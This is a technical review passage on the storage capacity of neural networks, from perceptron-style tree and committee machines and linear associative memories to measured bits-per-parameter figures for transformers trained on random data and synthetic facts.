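A tree machine with 1,000 weights and ReLU units can store about 2,650 random labels, a third more than a linear classifier. With tanh units, the gain over a linear classifier is only 15 per cent. These values are not proved, but Annesi and colleagues note that Stojnic obtained compatible ones by extending his comparison method. The calculations are also easy to get wrong. The first published one-step value for ReLU was 2.92, which the researchers corrected to 2.66 after Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan got a different answer.

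The simple estimate is far too high for strongly oscillating activations. If the activation is a single polynomial of degree k from the expansion above, its gain is k, so the formula gives a capacity of 2k patterns per weight, or 200 for degree 100. But in the one-step calculation, the capacity grows more slowly than the logarithm of k.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan warn that a nonlinearity can lower the capacity when the margin is large. At κ = 0.5, their simple formula gives 0.90 for ReLU and 0.96 for a linear activation. But this comparison depends on the scale of the outputs. ReLU outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.58, so a margin of 0.5 is harder to achieve. If the activation is rescaled so that its outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the same formula gives ReLU a higher capacity than the linear activation at every margin.

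### Sign units

The slope of the sign function is infinite at zero, so the gain is infinite and the formula gives no finite capacity. For a finite number of hidden units, Cover's theorem gives an upper limit. Each unit in the tree machine is a linear classifier with N/K weights, so it can label the P patterns in at most C(P, N/K) ways. The K units together can produce at most C(P, N/K)^K combinations, and the fixed output layer turns each combination into one labelling of the patterns. The machine can fit typical random labels only if this number is close to 2^P or larger.

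This limits the capacity to about 7.7 patterns per weight for 10 hidden units and about 11.6 for 100. The limit grows like log₂ K for large K. Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin published a bound of this kind in 1989. The same count applies to the fully connected machine, whose units also have N/K weights each.

The capacity calculated with the replica method stays within this bound and grows only as the square root of log K. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the number of patterns per weight by a factor of about 1.4.

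The difference between sign units and smoother ones also appears in the kernels of infinitely wide networks. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2022), in *On neural network kernels and the storage capacity problem*, point out that q̃ has the same form, up to a constant, as the kernel that random features approach as their number grows. The kernel compares two inputs by averaging over random weights, while q̃ compares two sets of weights by averaging over random inputs. The capacity stays finite at infinite width if the kernel has a finite slope where the two inputs coincide.

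Two inputs one degree apart have a linear kernel of 0.99985 and a sign kernel of 0.989. If the angle shrinks tenfold, the linear kernel's distance from 1 shrinks a hundredfold, but the sign kernel's shrinks only tenfold. In the capacity problem, two sets of hidden weights can therefore be nearly the same and still give noticeably different outputs. ReLU has a kink but no jump, so its kernel has a finite slope.

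Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan suggest that the sharpness of the activation function may matter in the brain. The branches of a neuron act somewhat like the hidden units of a tree machine, and some of them produce abrupt spikes. If these spikes were perfectly sharp, the number of patterns stored per synapse would grow with the number of branches. Sharpness would also help when few inputs are active at a time. Tanh and erf units then mostly receive values near zero, where they are almost linear, and the capacity of a tree machine built from them falls to 2 in the limit of very sparse activity. ReLU units are unaffected because their kink is at zero. Real spikes are not infinitely sharp, so the benefit to neurons remains a hypothesis.

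### Fully connected committee machines

In a fully connected machine, the K hidden units share their inputs, so their weight vectors can be coordinated. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the case where half the output weights c_k are +1 and half are −1, and there are many more inputs than hidden units. They found that after each unit's weight vector is multiplied by its c_k, any two of the resulting vectors have a slightly negative overlap, −1/(K−1). This is the lowest overlap all pairs can share, and it makes the K vectors add up to zero. They call this a division of labour between the units.

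The linear part of the activation explains why cancellation helps. In the notation used for random features, the linear part of g(u) is μ_1 u. Added over all the units, these linear parts amount to a single linear classifier with D effective weights, which is a negligible share of the KD weights in the network. It can store hardly any of the patterns, but it adds to the variance of the output. When the weight vectors cancel, so does this contribution, and the gain becomes

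(mean of g′(u)² − μ_1²)/μ_*²,

where μ_*² is the variance of the nonlinear remainder.

| Activation | Tree, one-step | Fully connected, simple | Fully connected, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf | 2.38 | 7.22 | 4.19 |
| ReLU | 2.66 | 5.50 | 3.81 |
| u² | 3.37 | 4.00 | 3.37 |

Erf benefits the most because its remainder contains only components of degree 3 and higher. The activation u² has no linear part to cancel, so its capacity per weight is the same in both architectures. The one-step values are probably still somewhat too high, as they were for the tree.

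Swapping two hidden units with the same output weight turns one solution into another. For ReLU, the two solutions belong to the same connected region at loads below about 0.9. Above that load, the solutions split into separate regions, and a swap leads from one region to another. For erf, the split happens abruptly at a load of about 4.14, just below the estimated capacity.

To test the theory, Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained networks with 10,000 hidden weights on random labels by gradient descent. They used ten datasets at each load and varied the ratio of inputs to hidden units from 0.5 to 50. With ReLU, the final loss rose suddenly at about 2.5 patterns per weight, whatever the ratio. With erf, the result depended on the ratio. At 50 inputs per unit, the case closest to the theory's assumptions, training succeeded up to about 3.8 patterns per weight. The overlap between units approached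 −1/(K−1), as predicted.

Training never succeeded above the calculated capacity, so the experiment did not refute the theory. It could not confirm the capacity either, because gradient descent may miss solutions that exist. Annesi and colleagues found a similar shortfall in the tree machine with 100 ReLU units. Training stopped finding solutions at a load clearly below 2.65 patterns per weight, and its success rate dropped more sharply in larger networks. Nobody knows whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

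Even so, training the hidden layer greatly increases the capacity of a network of a given size. One of the tested ratios corresponds to 100 inputs and 100 hidden units. Such a network stores about 200 random labels with frozen hidden weights and a trained readout, and about 25,000 with trained hidden weights. Nearly all of this increase comes from having 10,000 adjustable weights instead of 100, since the number of labels stored per trained weight rises only from 2 to 2.5.

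### Training close to the starting point

Proofs about trained hidden layers are easier when the weights barely move from their random starting values. If unit k starts with weight vector w_k and training adds a small vector a_k, the output before the sign is taken changes by about

Σ_k c_k g′(w_k·x)(a_k·x).

This is linear in the changes a_k. Training near the start is therefore the same as training a linear classifier on KD fixed features, each a raw input multiplied by the slope of one hidden unit. Machine-learning researchers call this lazy training, and they call the linear model the neural tangent model. The neural tangent model has as many trained weights as frozen ones, whereas the ordinary random features described earlier need D frozen weights for every trained one.

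Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved that this model can match any list of P real-valued labels exactly if the number of weights, KD, exceeds P by a factor of some power of log(KD). The proof assumes that the inputs are random directions and that P grows no faster than a power of D. As with least squares, fewer than P weights cannot match every list of labels, so the theorem is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. In simulations with 20 raw inputs and ReLU units, this factor seemed unnecessary, because the training error vanished as soon as KD passed P. If only the signs of the labels matter and the feature vectors are in general position, Cover's theorem doubles the limit to 2KD patterns.

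The proof also shows that the fit is stable, because the smallest eigenvalue of the P × P matrix of inner products between the patterns' feature vectors stays above a positive constant. If that eigenvalue were near zero, fitting some labels would require very large changes to the weights. When P is well below D², the constant is the variance of the slope g′(u), which is ¼ for ReLU.

Whether an actual network behaves like its linear approximation depends on the scale of its output. Montanari and Zhong consider 2K hidden units in pairs that start with equal weights and have opposite output weights, so the output starts at zero. If a large enough constant multiplies the output, tiny changes to the weights can fit the labels, and gradient descent reaches zero training error exponentially fast once KD exceeds P by the logarithmic factor. At the usual scale, their proof needs on the order of P²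 weights. They believe this requirement is a weakness of the proof.

They also prove a limit for two-layer networks whose weights may move as far as they like up to a maximum size L. Suppose the labels are random and the network gets clearly more than half of them right with a margin of at least δ. Then

P ≤ constant × KD × log(LD/δ).

The proof replaces the possible weights with a fine grid and counts the grid points. The logarithm is essentially the number of digits each weight needs to keep the outputs accurate to within δ, so this bound is another form of the counting bound. Storing many more patterns per weight requires very large weights, very small margins or both.

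### Memorising P patterns with about √P weights

In a worst-case construction, the designer chooses the weights freely and must be able to fit *every* labelling of a given set of inputs. In 1988 Eric Baum gave a construction with sign units that needs about one weight per pattern when the inputs are in general position. It takes the patterns with the rarer label, at most P/2 of them, and divides them into groups of D. For each group, a hyperplane passes through its D inputs and misses all the others. Two hidden units with hyperplanes on either side of this one detect whether an input lies in the thin slab between them. The construction therefore uses about P/D hidden units with D weights each, or about P weights in total.

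In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) constructed deep ReLU networks that memorise P inputs with only about √P parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The inputs only have to be bounded in length and some minimum distance apart. A million patterns would need on the order of 1,000 weights, which is hundreds of labels or more per weight.

The construction first projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then divides the points into about √P groups of about √P neighbours. For each group, the network stores two very long numbers, one whose digits list the positions of the group's points and one whose digits list their labels. Given an input, the early layers find its group and pass on the group's two numbers. The later layers read the digits a block at a time until a position matches the input, then output the corresponding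 label. Looking up the group takes about √P weights, and reading the digits takes about √P steps with a few weights each.

No ReLU network can fit every labelling of P inputs with far fewer than √P weights. Fitting every labelling requires a VC dimension of at least P, and the VC dimension of a ReLU network with N weights is at most of order N², apart from a logarithmic factor. Only very deep networks come close to this upper bound. Vardi and colleagues also prove that about P/L weights are enough for a network with L layers, for any L up to √P.

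Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved a similar result for transformers in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024). To memorise one label for each of P input sequences, a transformer needs only about √P parameters, and the length of the sequences hardly matters. About √(nP) parameters are enough to memorise a separate label for each of the n positions in every sequence. For a million sequences of length 100, labelling every position raises the count from about 1,000 to about 10,000, before logarithmic factors. Kajitsuka and Sato conclude that attention can identify a sequence efficiently, and that the difficulty is in the feed-forward layers, which have to attach a label to each position.

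### The cost in precision

The counting bound also applies to the √P constructions, so their N weights must store an average of at least P/N bits each. A network that memorises a million labels with 10,000 weights needs at least 100 bits per weight, and one with 1,000 weights needs at least 1,000 bits per weight. With ordinary 32-bit weights, no network can fit typical random labels on a million inputs with fewer than about 31,250 weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that high precision is necessary and sufficient for memorising with fewer weights than patterns.

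*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) restates their theorem with explicit formulas. The network is 12 units wide. For two labels, its depth is of order

√(P log P) + √(P/log P) × log R,

and the number of bits per weight is at most of order log D + √(P/log P) × log R. Here R is proportional to P²√D times the ratio of the longest input to the smallest distance between two inputs. Depth and precision both grow roughly like √P, so their product grows at least in proportion to P. The construction saves weights but not memory.

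The constants hidden in the bound also matter. If they were equal to 1, a network for a billion patterns with 100 raw inputs, none longer than ten times the smallest distance between any two patterns, would have about 480,000 layers. It would have about 75 million weights, roughly one for every 13 patterns, but the bound would allow more than 300,000 bits of precision per weight. For a million patterns, the same formula gives about 2 million weights, or two per pattern.

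Training is unlikely to find such solutions. If a label is stored in the thousandth binary digit of a weight, changing that weight by one part in 2^1000 changes the label. Even a tiny change to the weight alters many labels at once, so the slope of the loss at one weight value is almost useless for predicting the loss a small step away. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only 24 significant binary digits, and any noise in the weights would erase the later digits even at higher precision.

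In theoretical constructions, additional layers reduce the number of weights needed to store the data. But in experiments cited by Nishiyama and Ohzeki, Mario Geiger and colleagues trained networks of various depths on random data and found that storage capacity did not depend on the number of layers. Transformers trained on random data also store only a few bits per weight, although the constructions for them allow far more.

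## Storing associations in a matrix

Each pattern so far has carried one binary label. A language model also has to recall facts such as the capital of France, where the answer is one item among thousands. The simplest model of this kind of storage is the linear associative memory, which stores P pairs of d-dimensional vectors in a single d × d matrix W. It has N = d² adjustable weights. The first vector of each pair, the key v, represents the question, and the second, the target u, represents the answer. Given the key vᵢ, the memory computes a score for every target on the list,

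score of target j = uⱼ·(W vᵢ),

and outputs the target with the highest score. Association i is stored if the correct target uᵢ beats the other P − 1.

Vivien Cabannes and colleagues introduced this model, and Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied the version in which every key has its own target. The keys and targets are random vectors of length about 1 and stay fixed during training, because a single layer has to work with whatever vectors the rest of the network uses. Nichani and colleagues add up one outer product per pair,

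W = Σ uₖvₖᵀ,

which is Hebb's rule applied to pairs. The key vᵢ then retrieves uᵢ plus a mixture of the other targets, each weighted by the overlap of its key with vᵢ. They proved that this stores everything if d² exceeds P by some power of ln P. When they trained the matrix by gradient descent instead, the number of weights it needed grew in proportion to P ln P.

If the keys were all perpendicular, they would not interfere with each other, but d dimensions allow only d perpendicular keys. Storing more requires overlapping keys and a long list of targets. With two targets, the output depends only on the d numbers in (u₁ − u₂)ᵀW, so the memory is an ordinary linear classifier with a capacity of 2d keys, even though W has d² weights.

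### The best of P wrong scores

With the Hebbian sum, a key's own outer product contributes about 1 to the correct score. The other pairs add noise with standard deviation √P/d to every score, right or wrong. The chance that a Gaussian variable exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so the largest of P wrong scores is about √(2 ln P) standard deviations above zero. For a typical key, the correct score wins if 1 is greater than √(2P ln P)/d, or

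d² > 2P ln P.

The cavity method suggests the same limit for the best possible matrix. In units where the wrong scores have standard deviation 1, each correct score has to rise from around 0 to √(2 ln P), so its squared shortfall is about 2 ln P. The squared shortfalls of all P associations can sum to at most N = d².

With d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 associations, or 21.5 weights per association. These involve more than two billion comparisons between a correct and a wrong score, while a linear classifier with a million weights can fit only two million random patterns. But the comparisons are far from independent. All the comparisons for one key share the same correct score, so raising that score improves all of them.

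### Proving the threshold

In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that the critical value of d²/(P ln P) is 2 for Gaussian keys and targets. The probability that some matrix stores all P associations approaches 1 if this ratio stays above 2 and 0 if it stays below 2.

The Hebbian sum alone needs a ratio of 8. Its correct scores fluctuate as much as the wrong ones, so the lowest of the P correct scores is about √(2 ln P) standard deviations below the average. For even that score to exceed the wrong ones, the average has to be 2√(2 ln P) standard deviations, twice what a typical key needs. The average is d/√P standard deviations, so doubling it for the same P takes four times as many weights.

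Between ratios 2 and 8, the Hebbian sum fails on only a small share of keys. With a million associations and a ratio of 4 (d of about 7,400), the Gaussian approximation gives an error rate of roughly 0.6 per cent. Barnfield and colleagues repair these failures by dividing the coordinates into two blocks. They apply the Hebbian rule to the larger block and list the keys whose margin is too small. In the other block they store outer products for those keys only, each multiplied by the amount the key's margin has to rise. The list of keys doesn't depend on the second block, so that block's coordinates are still random, and the corrections are too few to interfere much with each other.

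This is useful for a proof but impractical, because the second block's share of the coordinates, (ln P)^(−1/8), goes to zero so slowly that it is still 72 per cent for a million associations.

To show that no W works below 2, Barnfield and colleagues rewrite each comparison as a condition on W: its inner product with the matrix (uᵢ − uⱼ)vᵢᵀ must be positive. If positive multiples of these matrices sum to zero, no W can meet every condition, because its inner product with the sum would have to be both positive and zero. The proof first finds multiples whose sum is very small, then shows that slightly adjusting the coefficients can cancel the remainder without making any of them negative. The first step needs targets that lie about d/√P standard deviations out in given directions. P random targets include enough of these only if d²/P is below 2 ln P, as in the extreme-value estimate.

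An earlier version of the paper had upper and lower bounds that did not match. Barnfield and colleagues used ChatGPT to help tighten both to 2.

### A separate list for each key

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same number by a different method in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. The original problem is hard to analyse because all the keys share one list of targets, so each target is the right answer for one key and a competitor for all the others. They therefore introduced a decoupled model, in which every key has its own independent list of P targets.

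In the decoupled model, any fixed W matches each key to the right target with probability 1/P. The mean fraction of matrices that store everything is therefore P^(−P), or e^(−P ln P), which suggests comparing P ln P with the number of weights. Finding the typical fraction requires averaging its logarithm, as in Gardner's problem. The replica method gives a capacity of P ln P/d² = ½, where the overlap between two typical solutions reaches 1. Giorlandino and colleagues then proved this threshold for the decoupled model. Together with the proof by Barnfield and colleagues, this shows that sharing the list does not lower the capacity at leading order.

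They also compared the two models by training matrices with gradient descent. The accuracy curves were indistinguishable at every size tested, and the singular values of the trained matrices had nearly the same distribution. The decoupled simulations stopped at d = 150 because storing a separate list for each key requires dP² numbers.

The scores show how the trained matrices beat the Hebbian sum. In both models, the wrong scores keep the Gaussian distribution they would have for a random matrix. Below capacity, the correct scores gather in a narrow band just above the highest competing score. The Hebbian sum adds the same amount to every correct score and leaves the random variation in place, so most associations get a larger boost than they need. The best matrix gives larger boosts to associations whose scores start lower.

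### Matrices of limited rank

Giorlandino and colleagues also considered W = QRᵀ, where Q and R are d × m matrices. This is a network of two linear layers with m hidden units, and W has rank at most m. The set of solutions is no longer convex, so the replica-symmetric formula might have been only an upper bound. They proved that it gives the exact capacity of the decoupled model. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the first version of the proof, which they then checked and rewrote with the model's help.

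Near capacity, the best matrix of rank m has the singular values of a random Gaussian matrix, with all but the largest m set to zero. This reduces the sum of the squared singular values, and the capacity falls by the same fraction. P ln P/d² is 0.50 at full rank, about 0.45 when m is half of d (the paper gives 0.46), and 0.31 when m is a quarter of d.

Halving the rank saves no memory, because Q and R together then have d² weights, as many as W. At a quarter of the full rank, they have half as many weights as W and store about 62 per cent as many associations. As m/d becomes small, P ln P per weight approaches 1, twice the value for an unrestricted matrix.

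For the original model, the theorem proves only that these capacities are achievable. The argument that rules out solutions with a shared list covers all matrices and does not use low rank. The argument that uses the rank applies only to separate lists. In simulations, the two models agreed at all three ranks.

### Slow convergence

In simulations of ordinary size, the matrices store noticeably more than the limit of ½ allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate threshold,

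d² ≈ P(2 ln P − 3 ln ln P),

which for d = 1,000 gives about 67,000 associations instead of 46,500. It comes from a simplified model in which the scores depend on the weights through independent random directions. In that model, the cheapest way to make the correct target win is to raise its score most of the way and push down the few wrong scores that are still higher. The saving accounts for the second term.

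Barnfield and colleagues located the transition at seven values of d and fitted a coefficient of −2.97 for the second term, close to the conjectured −3. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the capacity for d up to 512 and got 0.50 ± 0.01 by extrapolating to infinite size.

The second term shrinks very slowly relative to the first. By the conjectured formula, P ln P/d² is still about 0.70 at a million associations and comes within 5 per cent of ½ only at around 10⁷⁰. For any matrix a computer can hold, the theorem gives the right scale but underestimates the capacity.

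### Bits per weight

Converting the threshold into bits is simple arithmetic, not a result of either paper. Choosing one of P targets for each of P keys takes P log₂ P bits. At P ln P = d²/2, this is

1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per weight,

compared with 2 bits per weight for a binary classifier at capacity. With d = 1,000 and the conjectured 67,000 associations, the figure is higher, at about 1.07. Low-rank factors approach 1.44 bits per weight at leading order as m/d becomes small.

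The limit of 0.72 also applied to binary classifiers whose labels are nearly all the same, because in both cases the information is in rare events. With stored associations, the right target almost never ranks first by chance, so nearly every association needs a correction.

The factor ln P is unavoidable for any model whose parameters each hold a fixed number of bits, not just for linear memories. By the counting bound, such a model needs at least a constant times P ln P parameters to be able to store every possible assignment of P targets to P keys.

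### Ranking near the top

The correct target does not always need the highest score, for instance when a later layer chooses among the leading candidates. Barnfield and colleagues analyse the weaker requirement that the correct score exceed the *average* of the highest-scoring fraction r of its competitors. This guarantees the target a place in the top fraction r, because a group's average is at least as high as its lowest score.

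For a standard Gaussian variable, the average over the top fraction r is

κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r))/r.

This does not grow with P, so the logarithm disappears and the number of associations can be proportional to d². The critical load P/d² equals Gardner's α_c(κ), as if each association were a single binary pattern with margin κ.

| Top fraction r | Margin κ | Critical load P/d² | Associations for d = 1,000 | Lowest rank at the critical load |
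|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2,000,000 | top 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 660,000 | top 21% |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.25 | 250,000 | top 4% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.12 | 120,000 | top 0.4% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.08 | 81,000 | top 0.04% |

As r approaches 1, the competitors' average approaches zero. Each correct score then only has to be positive, which is the condition for a binary pattern at zero margin, so the capacity returns to 2. Setting r = 1/P in the formula gives a margin of about √(2 ln P) and recovers the threshold for the correct score to rank highest. However, the theorem covers only a fixed r, and the range between a fixed r and r = 1/P is an open question.

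The last column is stricter than the guarantee because the average of the top group is well above its lowest member. The theorem also allows a vanishing fraction of keys to miss the target rank. Its proof is a version of the cavity method in which removing one association also removes a competitor from every other key's list.

Barnfield and colleagues tested the predicted ranks in a simulation with d = 600, r = 0.15 and a load of 0.28. In theory, the trained matrix should rank nearly every correct target in the top 5.4 per cent, with most right at that cutoff. The results closely matched this prediction. At the same load, the Hebbian sum would rank the median target higher, in the top 3 per cent, but would put one target in twenty outside the top 40 per cent.

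### Adding a hidden layer

A d × d matrix can hold more associations only if the vectors get longer. A nonlinear hidden layer removes this restriction, because its width m can grow while d stays the same. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) gives an explicit construction in which each hidden unit is a fixed random feature, the product of two random projections of the key, and the output weights are a Hebbian sum over these features. The overlap between two keys in feature space is approximately the square of their original overlap, which reduces the interference.

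For keys and targets in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest gap between a correct and a wrong score is at least

1 − constant × √(P ln P/(md)).

The network has about 3md weights, so the number of weights it needs grows like P ln P, the slowest growth the counting bound allows. An earlier construction for hidden layers, by Nichani and colleagues, has extra powers of ln P in its guarantee. In experiments, it used between 10 and 104 times as many parameters as the best variant by Garcia and colleagues to store the same number of facts.

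A fact-storing network needs more than a positive gap to work reliably inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing a frozen fact-storing network of varying width behind an attention layer, which had to pick out the key from among irrelevant tokens. The network stored every fact as soon as the smallest gap became positive, but the transformer's answers stayed unreliable until the gap was well above zero. Attention passes on a slightly wrong version of the key, so the gap must be large enough to tolerate the error, just as a margin protects a linear classifier from noisy inputs.

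### Sequences of tokens

*Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, October 2026) introduced the token perceptron, which takes a whole sequence as its input. Each of the L positions holds a token, represented by a d-dimensional unit vector, and has its own d × d matrix. The model multiplies each token by the matrix for its position and adds the results to get an output vector. It has N = Ld² weights. The paper's theory keeps d fixed and makes the sequence long, whereas the theory of associative memories takes d to infinity.

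To measure storage, Bocchi and colleagues give each random sequence a random unit vector as its label. In the first version of the task, the component of the output along the label has to be at least κ. This is one inequality per sequence, however large d is, so the capacity per weight is the same as for a binary classifier:

P/N = α_c(κ√d).

The factor √d appears because an output of length about 1 typically has a component of only 1/√d along a given direction. At zero margin the model stores 2Ld² sequences, so its capacity per position grows as d². If the margin κ stays fixed as d grows, the total capacity is about Ld/κ².

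In the second version, the angle between the output and the label must stay below a fixed limit. The capacity depends strongly on that limit:

| Largest angle allowed | Sequences stored | For L = 1,000 and d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2Ld² | 32,000 |
| 45° | 2Ld | 8,000 |
| close to 0° | Ld²/(d − ½) | about 4,600 |

When the angle has to be close to zero, d − 1 components of the output must be zero for each sequence, and the remaining one must be positive. The zero conditions use up d − 1 dimensions of the weights, and the sign condition uses half a dimension, as it does for an ordinary binary pattern. Simulations with 1,000 positions and d up to 4 agreed with the formulas for both versions.

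Bocchi and colleagues compare the token perceptron, whose capacity grows like d², with factual-recall memories, where the number of associations grows like d²/ln d. The perceptron's capacity has no logarithmic factor because its output does not have to outscore a list of competitors. At 90 degrees, half of all possible labels count as correct for any given output, so each stored sequence accounts for only one bit.

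Having d² weights per connection does not guarantee this growth. The vector Hopfield network, whose neurons have d-dimensional states, also connects each pair of neurons with a d × d matrix. With Hebbian couplings, the number of patterns it can store as stable states falls as 1/d.

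## Measuring transformers against these limits

No calculation like Gardner's exists for a full transformer, so researchers measure its capacity by experiment. They train it on data that no rule can compress and check how much it retains.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained standard image networks on them with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted every label. A fully connected network with a single hidden layer and 1.21 million parameters fitted 99.3 per cent. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

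These experiments did not reach the networks' capacity. A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so the CIFAR-10 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter of the small Inception network. A linear classifier with as many weights can store twenty times that. Fitting random labels was surprising because the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. Finding a network's limit requires enlarging the dataset until the network can no longer fit it.

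### Random tokens

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures the storage capacity of language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the correct token, a compression program using the model can store that token in log₂(1/p) bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 normally takes 11 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of ¼, it takes only 2 bits, so the model must hold the other 9. In random data, no token helps predict another, so the savings over the whole dataset add up to the information stored.

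Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random 64-token sequences, each carrying 704 bits. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total stored levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit training and 3.83 in 32-bit training. A straight line fitted through the 16-bit models gave 3.64, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9.

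These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that store more. They also require long training. Every run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so each sequence in the largest dataset, which had 8 million, appeared only about 256 times. From that dataset, the model stored little more than half the amount it stored at the plateau.

The parameter count includes the embedding table, which holds a trained vector for every token in the vocabulary. One of the paper's side experiments supports counting it. Enlarging a small model's vocabulary from 128 to 2,048 tokens added 246,000 parameters, all of them embeddings, and the model stored 900,000 more bits. This is about 3.7 bits per added parameter, similar to the rest of the network.

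Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They then froze the model and trained LoRA adapters, which add a small low-rank correction to some of its weight matrices. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. With about 37,000 trained parameters, adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers and 2.03 in the attention layers.

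As in a random-feature classifier, the frozen weights did not need to be trained. An adapter on a randomly initialised model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were too small to give any token a probability above about 2 per cent. Adding a single trained multiplier for all the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits per parameter. The same adapter on a pretrained model, also with a trained multiplier, stored 2.96.

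### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used random facts in ordinary English, which are more natural to remember than random tokens. They invented up to 10 million people (20 million in some shorter runs), each with a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They then used sentence templates to turn these facts into biographies. The attributes carry 47.6 bits per person, and the name adds a few more. The researchers counted only the information in the names and attributes, not in the wording of the sentences.

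When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether deep or shallow. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Removing the feed-forward layers made no difference at 1,000 appearances, but at 100 it reduced the capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. When seven-eighths of the training text described people who appeared too rarely to be learned, the capacity for the useful facts fell about twentyfold at 100 appearances. Putting a special token in front of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The available storage was the same in both cases, so much of the loss came from training.

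Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter as one that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, counting all parameters in both.

### Lower figures from small models and rare sequences

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found a much lower capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Their transformers had two layers and between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters. Each input was a sequence of four random tokens, and its label was another random token from a vocabulary of 115, so each label carried 6.8 bits. They trained on eight dataset sizes, took the largest amount each model stored and fitted a line to the results.

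Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random binary sequences of 100 bits each. The kth most common sequence appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90 per cent of its bits correctly. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit per parameter for twelve-layer models.

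### Perfect recall and the size of the vocabulary

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, appeared to find a very different law. Their facts have the form (Paris, capital of, France), with the third item drawn at random from a list of entities. The model reads the first two items and must rank the correct third item highest. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, where the width d is the length of the vector that represents each token. They searched extensively for good training settings and trained on all the facts at every step, for up to 40,000 steps.

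The width they needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts P:

d ≈ 2.76 ln(P + 81) − 10.1

The width needed rose from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts, averaged over three runs. Outside the embedding table, a one-layer model of width 19 has only 4,617 parameters, so it seems to store 10.8 facts, or 152 bits, per parameter. The counting bound rules this out if only those parameters store anything, because even at 32 bits each they could hold only 148,000 bits, and the facts carry 700,000.

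The embedding table holds the rest. Each entity in these experiments has its own token and three facts, so the table grows in proportion to the number of facts. For the largest dataset, it has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,000 parameters, which is 99 per cent of the model. Counting all the model's parameters gives 0.16 facts, or 2.18 bits, per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report the same calculation and find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets.

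A constant number of bits per parameter also explains why the width grows logarithmically. Each of the n entities has three facts, and each fact takes log₂ n bits to store. If most of this information is in the entity's own row of the table, at about 2.2 bits per number, the row needs about 1.4 log₂ n numbers, which is 19 for 16,640 entities.

They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With fewer entities, each takes part in more relations and the table is smaller. The required width changed nearly eightfold. The last two columns below apply the same total count to their results.

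| Entities | Relations | Width needed | Total parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 55,800 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 50,200 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 40,400 | 2.1 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 36,100 | 1.8 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 33,600 | 1.8 |

At a fixed width of 8, the transformers stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth tested. Adding layers seemed to bring diminishing returns because sixteen layers stored only 6.6 times as many facts as one. But the sixteen-layer model has only about nine times as many parameters, since the layers are just part of the total, and each fact carries more bits when there are more possible answers.

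The result for OLMo-3, a more recent architecture, fits less well. OLMo-3 learned 6,240 facts at width 6, while the GPT-2 architecture needed a width of 14.3. It therefore stored about 2.7 bits per parameter if it has separate embedding tables for input and output, or about 5.3 if it uses one table for both, as the GPT-2 models do.

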